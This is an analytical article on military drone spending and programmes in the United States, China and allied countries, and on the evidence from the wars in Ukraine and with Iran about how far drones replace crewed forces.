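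The Senate committee also faced the choice Michael had described, and it mostly favoured the exquisite weapons. It moved $5.7 billion for the F-35 into the regular budget, a little under half of what the Pentagon had requested for the fighter through reconciliation. That is enough to buy 25 more F-35s and pay for upgrades and spare parts. The committee's $3 billion for DAWG is less than 6 percent of the reconciliation request for that office.

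This doesn't prove that senators dislike drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objects to one-time money for any weapon that needs steady orders, and it made the same complaint about missiles. It also notes that the department had committed only half of the defence money in the 2025 reconciliation law nearly a year after Congress passed it. Still, the F-35 has manufacturers and suppliers across the country to argue for it. Byron Callan, a defence analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programmes like DAWG's "don't employ a lot of people who vote". Brose predicted this kind of resistance in 2019.

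The delay also affects crewed aircraft. In 2026 the Air Force paid for almost all of its F-15EX fighters with reconciliation money, which a stopgap budget doesn't renew. Hadley reports that the Air Force therefore began fiscal 2027 with $115 million for a programme that was supposed to get $2.65 billion.

### Millions of drones and a new command

Despite these setbacks, Hegseth's plans grew. In October he asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to increase the Pentagon's stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. He spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years. Oliverio cautions that the $50 billion may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion in the budget request.

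Whether buying millions of drones is realistic depends on their size. The $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems would pay for around 480,000 LUCAS drones at about $35,000 each, and nothing else. Small FPV drones are much cheaper. In late 2025 the Pentagon told manufacturers it hoped to cut the price of a small attack drone from about $5,000 to $2,300. At the lower price, a million would cost $2.3 billion, which even the Senate's bill could cover if DAWG bought nothing but drones. So Hegseth could reach his total without the reconciliation bill, but only with small, short-range weapons. These would be of limited use in a war across the Pacific unless someone first carried them close to the enemy.

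Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to run these forces. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer, and its planners aim to have it working in a basic form by 1 October 2027. They intend to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January, according to Vincent. They also told the armed services to create career fields for robotics. A full new command needs legislation, but the planners say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

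The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger, armoured French army. The name suits the argument because Krepinevich's list of military revolutions begins with English archers, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

### Drones beside fighters, ships and tanks

The totals below cover both purchases and development of the main aircraft and armoured vehicles in the Congressional Research Service's tables of the 2027 request. The last row is DAWG's money for buying unmanned systems.

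| | 2027 request, $ billion | Left to reconciliation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighters | 36.2 | 12.4 |
| Crewed bombers | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 3.5 | 0 |
| Large drones, including CCAs | 5.8 | 0 |
| DAWG's purchases of unmanned systems | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The Pentagon asked for about six times as much for crewed fighters as for large drones, or about four times as much in the regular budget alone. If Congress had approved everything, large drones and DAWG's purchases together would have cost less than half as much as the crewed fighters, bombers and armoured vehicles. The Senate bill also includes $42 billion for shipbuilding, and all the warships named in the committee's summary carry crews.

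Drones and defences against them made up about 1.6 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget, if Congress granted what officials sought. Under the 2027 request, their share would have risen to nearly 5 percent. The Pentagon didn't plan to pay for this increase by cutting crewed fighters, because it wanted its total budget to grow by 44 percent.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the American drone most likely to take over a fighter pilot's work. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for the General Atomics and Anduril designs, and in September the first aircraft went to an experimental unit that is working out tactics for them (Newdick 2026, *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*). The Air Force requested $2.6 billion for CCAs in 2027, about half the $5 billion it wants for developing the crewed F-47.

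But the Air Force has tied the number of CCAs to the number of crewed fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said his planning figure of 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of 200 new crewed fighters and 300 F-35s. On that formula, buying fewer crewed fighters would mean buying fewer CCAs. If CCAs do well in exercises, the Air Force may still decide that it needs fewer F-47s, but that would only become clear from the size of the F-47 order, which is years away.

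Replacement has gone furthest in the US Army's helicopter force. In February 2024 the Army cancelled a new armed scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it. Its leaders said the war in Ukraine had shown that drones and satellites could do much of the scouting more cheaply. In April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to cut its crewed attack helicopter units and supplement the rest with swarms of inexpensive drones. The 2027 request includes $280 million for the Apache attack helicopter but lists no new ones. However, the Army asked for $2.3 billion for a new crewed assault helicopter to carry troops, a job that drones don't yet do.

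Some cuts to crewed aircraft have little to do with drones. The Air Force tried to cancel the E-7, a crewed radar plane, while it was planning for a smaller budget. The Pentagon reversed the decision in May. House appropriators then added money for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They added nearly $1.6 billion for the E-7 and raised the regular budget for the Navy's crewed F/A-XX fighter from about $70 million to $920 million. They also provided $300 million for the Army's Gray Eagle drone, for which the Army had requested $60 million.

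### China's unmanned forces

Chinese strategists divide modern military change into three stages. Armies first mechanised, then "informatised" by connecting their forces with computers and networks, and are now starting to "intelligentise" by having AI do more of the sensing, planning and fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up its work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. These ideas closely resemble the second stage that Soviet theorists predicted in the 1980s, although neither the white paper nor Xi's speech called for an end to crewed forces.

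At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed the GJ-11, a stealthy strike drone, along with several unmanned jets that resembled fighters. It also showed two types of very large underwater drone and some ground robots. Two months later the Chinese air force released a video of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20, its main stealth fighter, and a J-16D, a crewed jet that jams radars. The parade is weak evidence that these weapons are in service, since some of the vehicles could be prototypes or mock-ups. The video is stronger evidence, and suggests that the GJ-11 has at least begun to train with crewed units.

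China has also turned some of its old J-6 fighters, which it first built around 1960, into drones, and showed one at an air show in September 2025. These drones aren't replacing crewed fighters, because the air force had already retired the J-6 as a fighter and bought newer crewed jets to do its work.

Outsiders know little about how many drones China's armed forces have. China publishes its total defence budget, which officially grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, but no figure for drones. Analysts can count large aircraft in satellite photographs of airfields, but not FPV drones stored in warehouses. Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones, so the country could probably produce small military ones in enormous quantities. That capacity doesn't show how many the armed forces own or have learned to use.

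China's investment in crewed weapons is much easier to see. It commissioned its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, in November 2025, and it continues to build J-20s. Since December 2024 it has flown at least one new large stealth fighter with a cockpit. An amphibious assault ship, the *Sichuan*, also began sea trials in November 2025. Many analysts expect its catapult to launch drones, but the ship has a large crew. China has also added a second seat to a version of the J-20, probably so that the extra crew member can direct drones.

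### Turkey's unmanned fighter and other purchases

In November 2026 the Turkish company Baykar announced that the first three Kizilelma jets had entered service, and called them the world's first operational unmanned fighters. Newdick notes that this depends on the definition of a fighter, but the Kizilelma fits the term better than most armed drones do. It flies at up to nine-tenths of the speed of sound, carries about 1,400 kilograms and can operate about 900 kilometres from its base. In November 2025 one shot down a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile, and a month later two flew in close formation under software control. It remains unclear how well a Kizilelma can find, identify and fight an enemy aircraft by itself.

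Turkey intends its unmanned Kizilelma jet to complement the Kaan, a crewed stealth fighter still in development, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy 20 crewed Typhoons from Britain. Its assault ship *Anadolu* is one partial case of replacement. Turkey had planned to fly F-35s from the ship, but the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles. Baykar is now working on a Kizilelma that can use short decks, which would give Turkey an unmanned jet in place of the crewed one it could not get.

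Australia is buying unmanned weapons to accompany and add to its crewed forces. In December 2025, after an MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone, the government committed about A$1.4 billion to the programme, including money for six more of these unmanned jets, which fly alongside crewed aircraft. Three months earlier, it had signed an A$1.7 billion contract for Ghost Sharks, large underwater drones for surveillance and attack. It expects to spend far more on crewed nuclear-powered submarines, up to A$368 billion over three decades.

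Britain has the most ambitious stated target. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review calls for the army to move to a mix of 20 percent crewed platforms, 40 percent reusable ones and 40 percent "consumables". The army could reach that mix while keeping all its tanks and adding more drones around them, because the consumables include shells and missiles, which armies have always used up, as well as one-way attack drones. The army is still upgrading 148 tanks, and a few weeks after the review the government announced that it would buy 12 more F-35s.

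In 2025, Taiwan invited bids to supply nearly 50,000 small drones by 2027. These would give its army a new way to attack landing craft and troops on the beaches. Taiwan has also ordered 66 new F-16 fighters and 108 Abrams tanks, though many American advisers have urged it to spend less on large weapons that China could destroy early in a war.

Japan has gone further than any of these countries in giving up a type of crewed aircraft. Its 2022 defence plan called for the army to replace its attack and observation helicopters with drones. Like the US Army's cuts, the plan affects aircraft that fly low and slowly near the front, where a soldier with a portable missile can shoot them down.

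### More companions than replacements

| Purchase | Effect on crewed forces |
|---|---|
| Japan's attack and scout drones | Replace helicopters |
| US Army's attack and scout drones | Replace a planned scout helicopter and some attack helicopters |
| US CCA | Accompanies fighters |
| US MQ-25 | Accompanies fighters and takes over some of their refuelling flights |
| China's GJ-11 | Accompanies fighters |
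| Turkey's Kizilelma | Accompanies fighters, but may fill a gap left by the F-35 at sea |
| Australia's MQ-28 | Accompanies fighters |
| US one-way attack drones | Add a cheap long-range weapon |
| China's large underwater drones | Add to crewed submarines |
| Australia's Ghost Shark | Adds to crewed submarines |
| Taiwan's small drones | Add a short-range weapon |

Of these eleven purchases, two replace crewed systems, five accompany them and four add something new. The list isn't a random sample, and a purchase can change groups. For example, if Australia's new submarines arrive very late, its Ghost Sharks may have to take over some of their patrols. LUCAS and similar drones do some work that the United States would otherwise give to Tomahawk cruise missiles, but those are uncrewed too, so this doesn't count as replacing a crewed system.

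No country covered here has cancelled a crewed fighter because it had an unmanned one to replace it, and the United States, China and Turkey are all developing new crewed fighters. Helicopters are the exception, perhaps because cheap drones can already scout and attack vehicles near the front. A fighter's work is harder for a drone to do, and a drone that could do all of it might not be cheap.

### Who is reacting to whom?

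If rivalry drives these purchases, we would expect governments to cite their rivals' programmes and follow them soon after. Replicator only partly fits the first expectation, because Hicks cited China's ships, missiles and soldiers rather than its drones. China had also been building up those forces for decades, so their growth doesn't explain why the Pentagon acted in 2023. The war in Ukraine, then in its second year, better explains the timing.

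Officials defended the much larger request for DAWG mainly with battlefield evidence. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees planning for the Joint Staff, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The Senate committee ranked China first among the threats its bill addresses, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it also complained that the armed forces were slow to apply the lessons of recent wars. These views are compatible, since the lessons from Ukraine matter more to a country that expects to fight China.

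Strike drones have the clearest timeline, and it fits the theory badly. The American X-47B landed on a carrier in July 2013. The Chinese aircraft that became the GJ-11, which resembles it, first flew that November. China must have started work on it years earlier, quite possibly with American designs in mind. But in 2016 the Pentagon gave up its own carrier-based strike drone and chose a tanker instead. China continued its programme and paraded the GJ-11 in 2019. If the United States had been reacting strongly to Chinese drones, we would expect it to have kept its strike drone programme.

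Unmanned wingmen are a better example of states reacting to each other. The American XQ-58 Valkyrie, a cheap jet meant to fly with crewed fighters, first flew in 2019, and in 2021 a Chinese state company exhibited the FH-97, which looks very similar. China's 2019 white paper accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and warned that China might fall a generation behind. This reads like a government reacting to a rival, but it doesn't show that fear of American drones produced the FH-97, because companies also copy designs that they think will sell.

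Turkey's motives seem mostly different. Losing the F-35 gave it a reason to develop its own jets, and Baykar is a private company that earns most of its money from exports. Taiwan is plainly arming against China, but it would want small drones to stop an invasion even if China had none, so its order is a reaction to Chinese power in general.

Spending on defences against drones is the best evidence that states are arming in response to each other. A military buys these defences only because someone else has drones, and the Pentagon's funding request for them rose from $3.1 billion to at least $14.4 billion in the year that Iran attacked American bases in the Middle East. The Pentagon's purchases of attack drones are harder to interpret, because it might want those regardless of what its enemies had.

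Overall spending is mixed evidence of an arms race. Even after inflation, the 44 percent increase the Pentagon requested is far above the 10 percent a year that Wallace considered a sign of a race. But Congress has so far frozen spending, and part of the request would replace missiles fired at Iran. China's official increase of 7.2 percent is above Wallace's range for normal growth but below his threshold for a race. It's impossible to tell from these figures how much each country would have spent on drones without the other, and China doesn't publish budgets detailed enough to match its purchases to American ones year by year.

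## What have recent wars shown?

The 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh first persuaded many people that drones could beat a conventional army. That was more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war that officials now mostly point to when they ask for money for drones.

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan took 44 days to defeat Armenian forces in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. It flew Turkish TB2s, which are armed drones much smaller than a Reaper, and Israeli Harops, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. It also sent old biplanes without pilots towards the Armenian lines, so that air defence crews would fire at them and give away their positions. Most of Armenia's air defences were old Soviet systems that coped badly with small, slow aircraft, but some commentators still declared the tank obsolete as videos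 of burning tanks spread quickly. Azerbaijan also needed infantry to take the ground. Its soldiers decided the war by capturing the hilltop town of Shusha, partly by climbing the cliffs around it.

Ukraine flew the same TB2s in 2022, with some success in the first weeks. Russian air defences then made them too risky to use near the front. Far smaller and cheaper drones changed the war, and both sides lost thousands of them.

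### Millions of drones a year

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 drones of all types | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million of all types | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | 4 to 4.5 million of all types, including 2 to 3 million FPVs | 2 million FPVs, or more than 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 to 10 million of all types | 7.3 million FPVs planned |

The Ukrainian totals up to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* and from OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. A deputy defence minister said Ukraine planned to make 7 million drones in 2026. In July, President Zelensky said the country was already making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives an estimate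 of 8 to 9 million for this year's FPV drones alone.

Russian output is harder to establish. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put it at about 2 million FPVs in 2025. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, "3 million more than last year" (RBC-Ukraine). That implies more than 4 million in 2025, twice the think tank's figure. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, relayed the exact planned figure of 7.3 million from Ukrainian military intelligence, according to Romanenko (2026) in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*. Syrskyi has good reason to study Russian factories carefully, but also to emphasize how much they produce when he asks allies for help.

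Sources also apply the same figure to different categories of drone. OSW forecast 4.5 million Ukrainian drones of all types for 2025. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, gives the same figure for FPVs alone.

Ukraine's forces also used considerably fewer drones in 2025 than the factories made. Molloy reports that they used a little over 200,000 a month, or roughly 2.5 million in the year. Some of the rest probably went to training and stocks, and some must have arrived broken or out of date. OSW found that a typical brigade was using several hundred FPVs a month and needed about 2,500.

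Even the lowest of these figures is very large compared with other countries' output. The United States, for example, makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Euromaidan Press cites.

### Who counts the casualties?

Drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations report cited in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Molloy also attributes about 80 percent of casualties to drones, and 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine has damaged or destroyed to small drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026)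 reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put drones' share of strikes at 95 percent, though many strikes wound nobody.

The most detailed count comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which announced on 27 October that drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties that the General Staff claimed, or 71 percent. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) repeats the total, but ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency, so its report is not independent confirmation.

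The ministry checks its figures. Units upload a video of each hit to Delta, the army's battlefield software, and a government office called Brave1 reviews it. Confirmed hits earn units points that they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. The videos make it hard to invent a hit, but the points give units a reason to claim as many as they can. A video also can't always show whether a man lying still is dead, or whether another crew has already claimed him.

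The drones' share could look larger than it is, because drone strikes are filmed more consistently than artillery strikes. A soldier killed by a shell in a wood at night may never be counted. The 71 percent may also combine two different methods, if the General Staff estimates the total and the ministry counts only the drone hits it has on video.

Still, people with different interests describe the same change. Some Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers reaching certain parts of the front survive 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. That number is little better than a rumour, but the bloggers had no reason to exaggerate the success of Ukrainian drone crews. The share of casualties caused by drones is uncertain by perhaps 20 percentage points, but it has risen by much more than that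 since 2022.

### Twenty kilometres from the front

Along the front in Ukraine is a strip where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves, which soldiers call the "kill zone". In September, Ukrainian military spokesman Viktor Trehubov said that it had reached 20 kilometres and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes the zone as 10 to 20 miles wide, along a front of more than 700 miles.

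Valentyn Bohdanov, who commands a Ukrainian tank platoon, told Reuters that tanks "won't enter an open field". His T-72 sits under netting near the front and fires like an artillery piece. Further back, supply trucks drive on roads covered with nets, and one drone hunter recalled 54 drones attacking a single target within an hour. The chief doctor of a hospital in Kharkiv said that wounded soldiers now wait more than three days on average to reach a hospital, because drones target the vehicles that would collect them. The doctor once received a patient who had worn a tourniquet for over two months.

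Drones are also a danger beyond the kill zone. From January 2026 Russia fitted many of its drones with Starlink terminals. The terminals let the drones threaten supply routes deeper behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

The kill zone has pushed crewed vehicles out of the attack, and infantry have partly replaced them. Small groups of soldiers on foot now make most of the assaults that armoured columns used to lead, and more of Russia's soldiers near the front walk instead of riding in vehicles.

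Drones can't be the original cause of the stalemate, though, because the front had mostly settled by the end of 2022, when drones were still causing fewer than a tenth of casualties. Mines, artillery and a shortage of trained troops had already stopped most large attacks. Drones have since made it much harder to get the front moving again. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026.

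### How often does an FPV hit?

Most FPVs miss or never arrive. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. Dasdan cites a 2026 account in which about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is beyond radio range.

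If a $500 drone has a 10 percent chance of hitting its target, each hit costs $5,000 on average. At a 30 percent success rate, the cost falls to under $1,700. Both amounts are small compared with the value of a tank, which is worth millions of dollars.

Syrskyi's figures look better, but they cover every kind of unmanned system, so they don't give a hit rate for FPVs. He said Ukraine's unmanned systems flew or drove nearly 357,000 combat missions in April and struck more than 160,700 verified targets, or 45 hits for every 100 missions. The total includes heavy drones that drop several bombs and fly home. According to Molloy, the best known of these, the Vampire, was the most effective strike weapon on the battlefield in 2025 by the army's own points system. A "target" can also be an antenna or an empty dugout. By the ministry's count, drones kill or badly wound about 30,000 Russians in an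 average month, which is less than a fifth of the number of targets struck in April.

Syrskyi's figures are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of nine in ten. Even if every mission in April had been a single FPV, that failure rate would mean FPVs hit only about 36,000 targets. Bombers and other reusable drones would then have to account for most of the remaining 125,000, and FPVs could hardly be causing 60 percent of Russia's losses. Perhaps Ukraine counts several FPVs sent at one target as a single mission, or perhaps the nine-in-ten figure describes only the most heavily jammed parts of the front. The success rate of 20 to 40 percent that Watling and Reynolds found fits the other evidence better.

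### Jamming, cable and interceptors

Each side has spent the war looking for ways to stop the other's drones, and then for ways around whatever was stopping its own.

| Step | How long it took | What it overcame | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New radio bands and digital video | About a year, between 2024 and 2025, and still changing | Jammers built for two common bands | Wider jamming, hills and distance |
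| Fibre-optic cable | Two years from a 2022 prototype to combat in March 2024 | All radio jamming | Shotguns, nets and trees |
| Terminal guidance | In use on some drones by late 2025 | Jamming close to the target | Anything that hides the target from the camera |
| Interceptor drones | About a year from a 2023 proposal to a first success in February 2024 | The cost and scarcity of missiles | Faster drones and poor radar coverage |

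In 2023 most FPV drones used radio links around 868 or 915 megahertz, so a fairly simple jammer covering both could protect a vehicle or a trench. Their video was analogue, and anyone with a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency could watch it and see where the drone was heading. Drone makers responded by spreading their links from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz and switching to digital video, which can hop between frequencies. Covering that whole range takes many more jammers, and Molloy finds that neither the equipment nor its coverage along the front has kept up.

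A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link. One Ukrainian company built such a drone in 2022, but it paid $1,000 for 500 metres of cable, and the idea was not developed further for a while. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash, documented Russian FPVs controlled by cable. According to Molloy, Ukrainians had copied them within a week, although producing cable in quantity took much longer. By January 2026 both sides' cable drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports describe ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia is trying to reach 65.

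A drone controlled through a cable can fly down a stairwell into a basement, where a radio drone would lose its signal. It can also land beside a road and wait for a truck. Some crews use one to destroy an enemy jammer and then send cheaper radio drones through the gap in the jamming. Soldiers have resorted to physical defences against cable drones, mainly nets and hunting shotguns. In the woods of Kursk, Russian crews had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many of the drones down. Around Pokrovsk, so much discarded cable covers the ground that it wraps around vehicles' wheels and stops them.

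Terminal guidance avoids the need for a cable and its added weight. According to Dasdan, by late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could finish an attack on their own once locked on to a target.

Interceptors are small drones that attack other drones physically rather than jamming their signals. When an instructor proposed them around 2023, Ukrainian soldiers thought a small drone couldn't hit a fast-moving aircraft. A Ukrainian FPV destroyed a fixed-wing drone in February 2024, and Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025. By early 2026 its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day. Each costs between $1,000 and $5,000. According to Molloy, one brigade that flies them says interceptors now account for one in three Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine, though the brigade is not a neutral source.

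Russia is already responding with faster drones. In June, Syrskyi said Russia planned to raise the share of jet-powered drones in its strikes to half (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). The new models fly at about 500 kilometres an hour, more than twice as fast as the propeller-driven Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia builds under licence. Many of today's interceptors would struggle to catch them.

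The speed of these changes matters to anyone planning to buy millions of drones. A stock of FPV drones with 2023 radios would have been nearly useless on much of the front two years later. Russia copied Ukraine's separate drone branch, Ukraine copied Russia's cable-guided drones, and each held its lead for months at most. Those leads were much shorter than the few years Krepinevich found in his history of military revolutions.

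### Steering, homing and choosing

Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. Connecting drones to their pilots by cable, like most other responses to jamming, kept the pilot in control. How much the software does varies with the job.

Navigation is the most automated task. People choose a long-range drone's target, such as a refinery, and plan its route before launch. The drone then flies there by itself, which may take ten hours. One of Molloy's interviewees, who works on such missions, described mapping terrain and altitude along every possible route to find a safe corridor, and considered this planning more important than the drone.

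Some drones used in combat have terminal guidance, which still leaves the choice of target to the operator, but neither side publishes how many. The number can't be inferred from production figures, which run into the millions, because most FPVs are built as ordinary remotely operated weapons.

Machine selection of targets is much rarer. Dasdan says drone makers on both sides are still experimenting with software that recognises targets by itself. Russia's V2U may already do more, if the Ukrainian account of it is right. A soldier whose brigade uses 14 types of interceptor told Molloy that fully autonomous ones "are not there yet", although target selection would seem easiest to automate in interceptors, since their targets are unmanned and the sky is fairly empty.

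Much of the effort in 2026 has gone into letting operators control drones from farther away. On the night of 24 March, Ukrainian operators far behind the front destroyed Shaheds with remotely controlled interceptors, the first confirmed case of this. In April Fedorov said Ukraine was expanding the system so that crews could fight from Kyiv, Lviv or even abroad. Other drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards and receive commands over the mobile phone network. Jamming gives militaries a reason to adopt autonomy, but in this war it has given them at least as much reason to improve communications. Militaries usually seem happy to keep using human operators when they can keep them connected.

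### Robots for trucks and stretchers

Machines most clearly replace soldiers in supply and evacuation. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. Their role has grown since, and Syrskyi said in June that they were handling a significant part of front-line supply, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сирський оцінив перевагу Сил оборони над Росією за напрямком FPV-дронів*. The General Staff puts production at tens of thousands a year and openly describes this as replacing personnel.

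The TerMIT, a common ground robot, is a low tracked vehicle that carries about 300 kilograms. It can bring ammunition forward, lay mines and take a wounded soldier back. Andriy Meskov, a drone pilot, left the front on a ground robot after an FPV drone shattered his knee. Heavy drones also deliver supplies, up to 15 kilograms at a time, and have sustained surrounded units for days. Losing a $20,000 drone on such a trip is much easier to accept than losing a truck and its driver.

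Ground robots attack less often than they carry supplies. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had assaulted a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, and in July 2025 another said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, reported that Ukrainian TerMIT robots armed with machine guns fired on Russian FPV drones in August 2026. Such episodes are real but small, and the units involved had an incentive to film their successes. Even with supply runs included, ground robots carry out few missions compared with aerial drones. Their missions in January equaled about 2 percent of all the unmanned missions Ukraine reported for April.

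Unmanned forces also need many people. Russia's new drone branch had 80,000 members at the start of 2026 and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*. Drone operators are no longer inside the vehicle, but they are often still within range of the enemy. Ukraine claims to have suppressed more than 7,700 Russian drone operators' positions in April. Crews on both sides place their antennas well away from themselves because the signal reveals the antenna's location.

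### Boats against a fleet

Ukraine had almost no navy left by the spring of 2022, but it later drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western part of the sea, partly with unmanned boats. These are low, fast craft a few metres long that carry a large explosive charge, and an operator steers them over a satellite link. They attacked the harbour at Sevastopol in October 2022. In early 2024 they sank a missile boat, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks. By then Russia had moved many of its larger ships east to Novorossiysk, and cargo ships were carrying Ukrainian grain again.

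Later boats carried anti-aircraft missiles. Ukraine said one shot down a helicopter at the end of 2024 and others destroyed Su-30 fighters in May 2025.

Ukraine's drone boat campaign in the Black Sea provides some of the best evidence for unmanned weapons, because outsiders could check much of it. Satellites photographed the empty berths at Sevastopol, and Russia could not hide a missing landing ship for long. But Ukraine did not rely on the boats alone. Its anti-ship missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022, and crewed Su-24 bombers launched some of the cruise missiles that hit Sevastopol in 2023. Turkey had also closed the straits to warships, so Russia couldn't bring in replacements. The boats kept Russian ships away from the coast but could not escort a convoy, search a merchant ship or land troops.

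Ukraine's long-range drones have filled a similar gap in the air. Its few crewed bombers could not survive a flight to a refinery deep inside Russia. Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and about 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. Between January and May 2026, strikes hit at least 15 refineries and put between a third and 40 percent of Russia's refining capacity out of action, although a damaged refinery may be working again within weeks. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May, which supports the reported scale of the campaign but not the reported damage.

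In both cases, drones gave Ukraine a capability it lacked, rather than replacing a crewed fleet or bomber force it could have used instead.

### What still needs soldiers, guns and pilots

Molloy repeats an army cliché that drones cannot hold ground, and the war in Ukraine mostly supports it. A drone can kill everyone in a trench, but soldiers still have to occupy it. Ukraine can now watch and bombard a stretch of front with very few soldiers in it, but when Russian infantry slip through in fog, Ukrainian infantry usually have to clear them out.

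Bad weather limits the use of drones in ways that production figures don't reflect. In November 2025 Russia sent a column of vehicles into Pokrovsk during several days of thick fog, which had blinded the drones that would normally have destroyed it. Cold drains batteries, ice forms on propellers, and high winds keep small drones on the ground. Artillery can fire in all these conditions. It also works with drones as often as it competes with them, because a small drone overhead lets gunners see where each shell landed, and they can then hit a target with a few rounds instead of dozens. The use of FPV drones in Ukraine grew so quickly partly because shells were scarce.

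Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that it was too soon to write off the tank. Tanks still fight in towns and in bad weather, and Lee expects another technical change to make movement possible again. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian units have begun to find new ways of attacking with infantry, vehicles and drones together. Kaushal writes in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russia has not found a coherent way to restore movement.

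Crewed aircraft remain important too, even though neither side can fly safely over the other's territory. Russian jets release thousands of glide bombs a month from well behind the front. Each bomb can carry hundreds of kilograms of explosive, enough to collapse a building that an FPV drone would barely damage. Ukraine's F-16s spend much of their time shooting down cruise missiles and drones.

### The war with Iran

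American and Israeli aircraft began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran replied with missiles and one-way attack drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Early in March a drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The United States also used a one-way drone, LUCAS, which made its debut in this war.

Shooting such drones down is expensive if the defender uses the wrong weapon. A modern Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, as much as 114 drones at Molloy's figure of $35,000 each. But a defender should weigh the missile's cost against the damage the drone would have done, and $4 million is worth spending to protect a full barracks or a large radar. Running out of interceptors is the more serious problem. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of them in 2025. Russia makes 404 Shahed-type drones a day, according to Syrskyi in Free Malaysia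 Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026), so it could match a year of interceptor deliveries in a day and a half. Crewed fighters can shoot drones down with guided rockets that cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Ukraine's interceptors cost even less.

Even a very good defence lets some drones through. Ukraine stopped 92 percent of Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026, according to Molloy. At that rate, eight of every hundred drones arrive. A hundred drones cost $3.5 million, so each arrival costs the attacker about $440,000. That is less than a quarter of the price of a Tomahawk, although a Tomahawk carries a much bigger warhead and is harder to stop.

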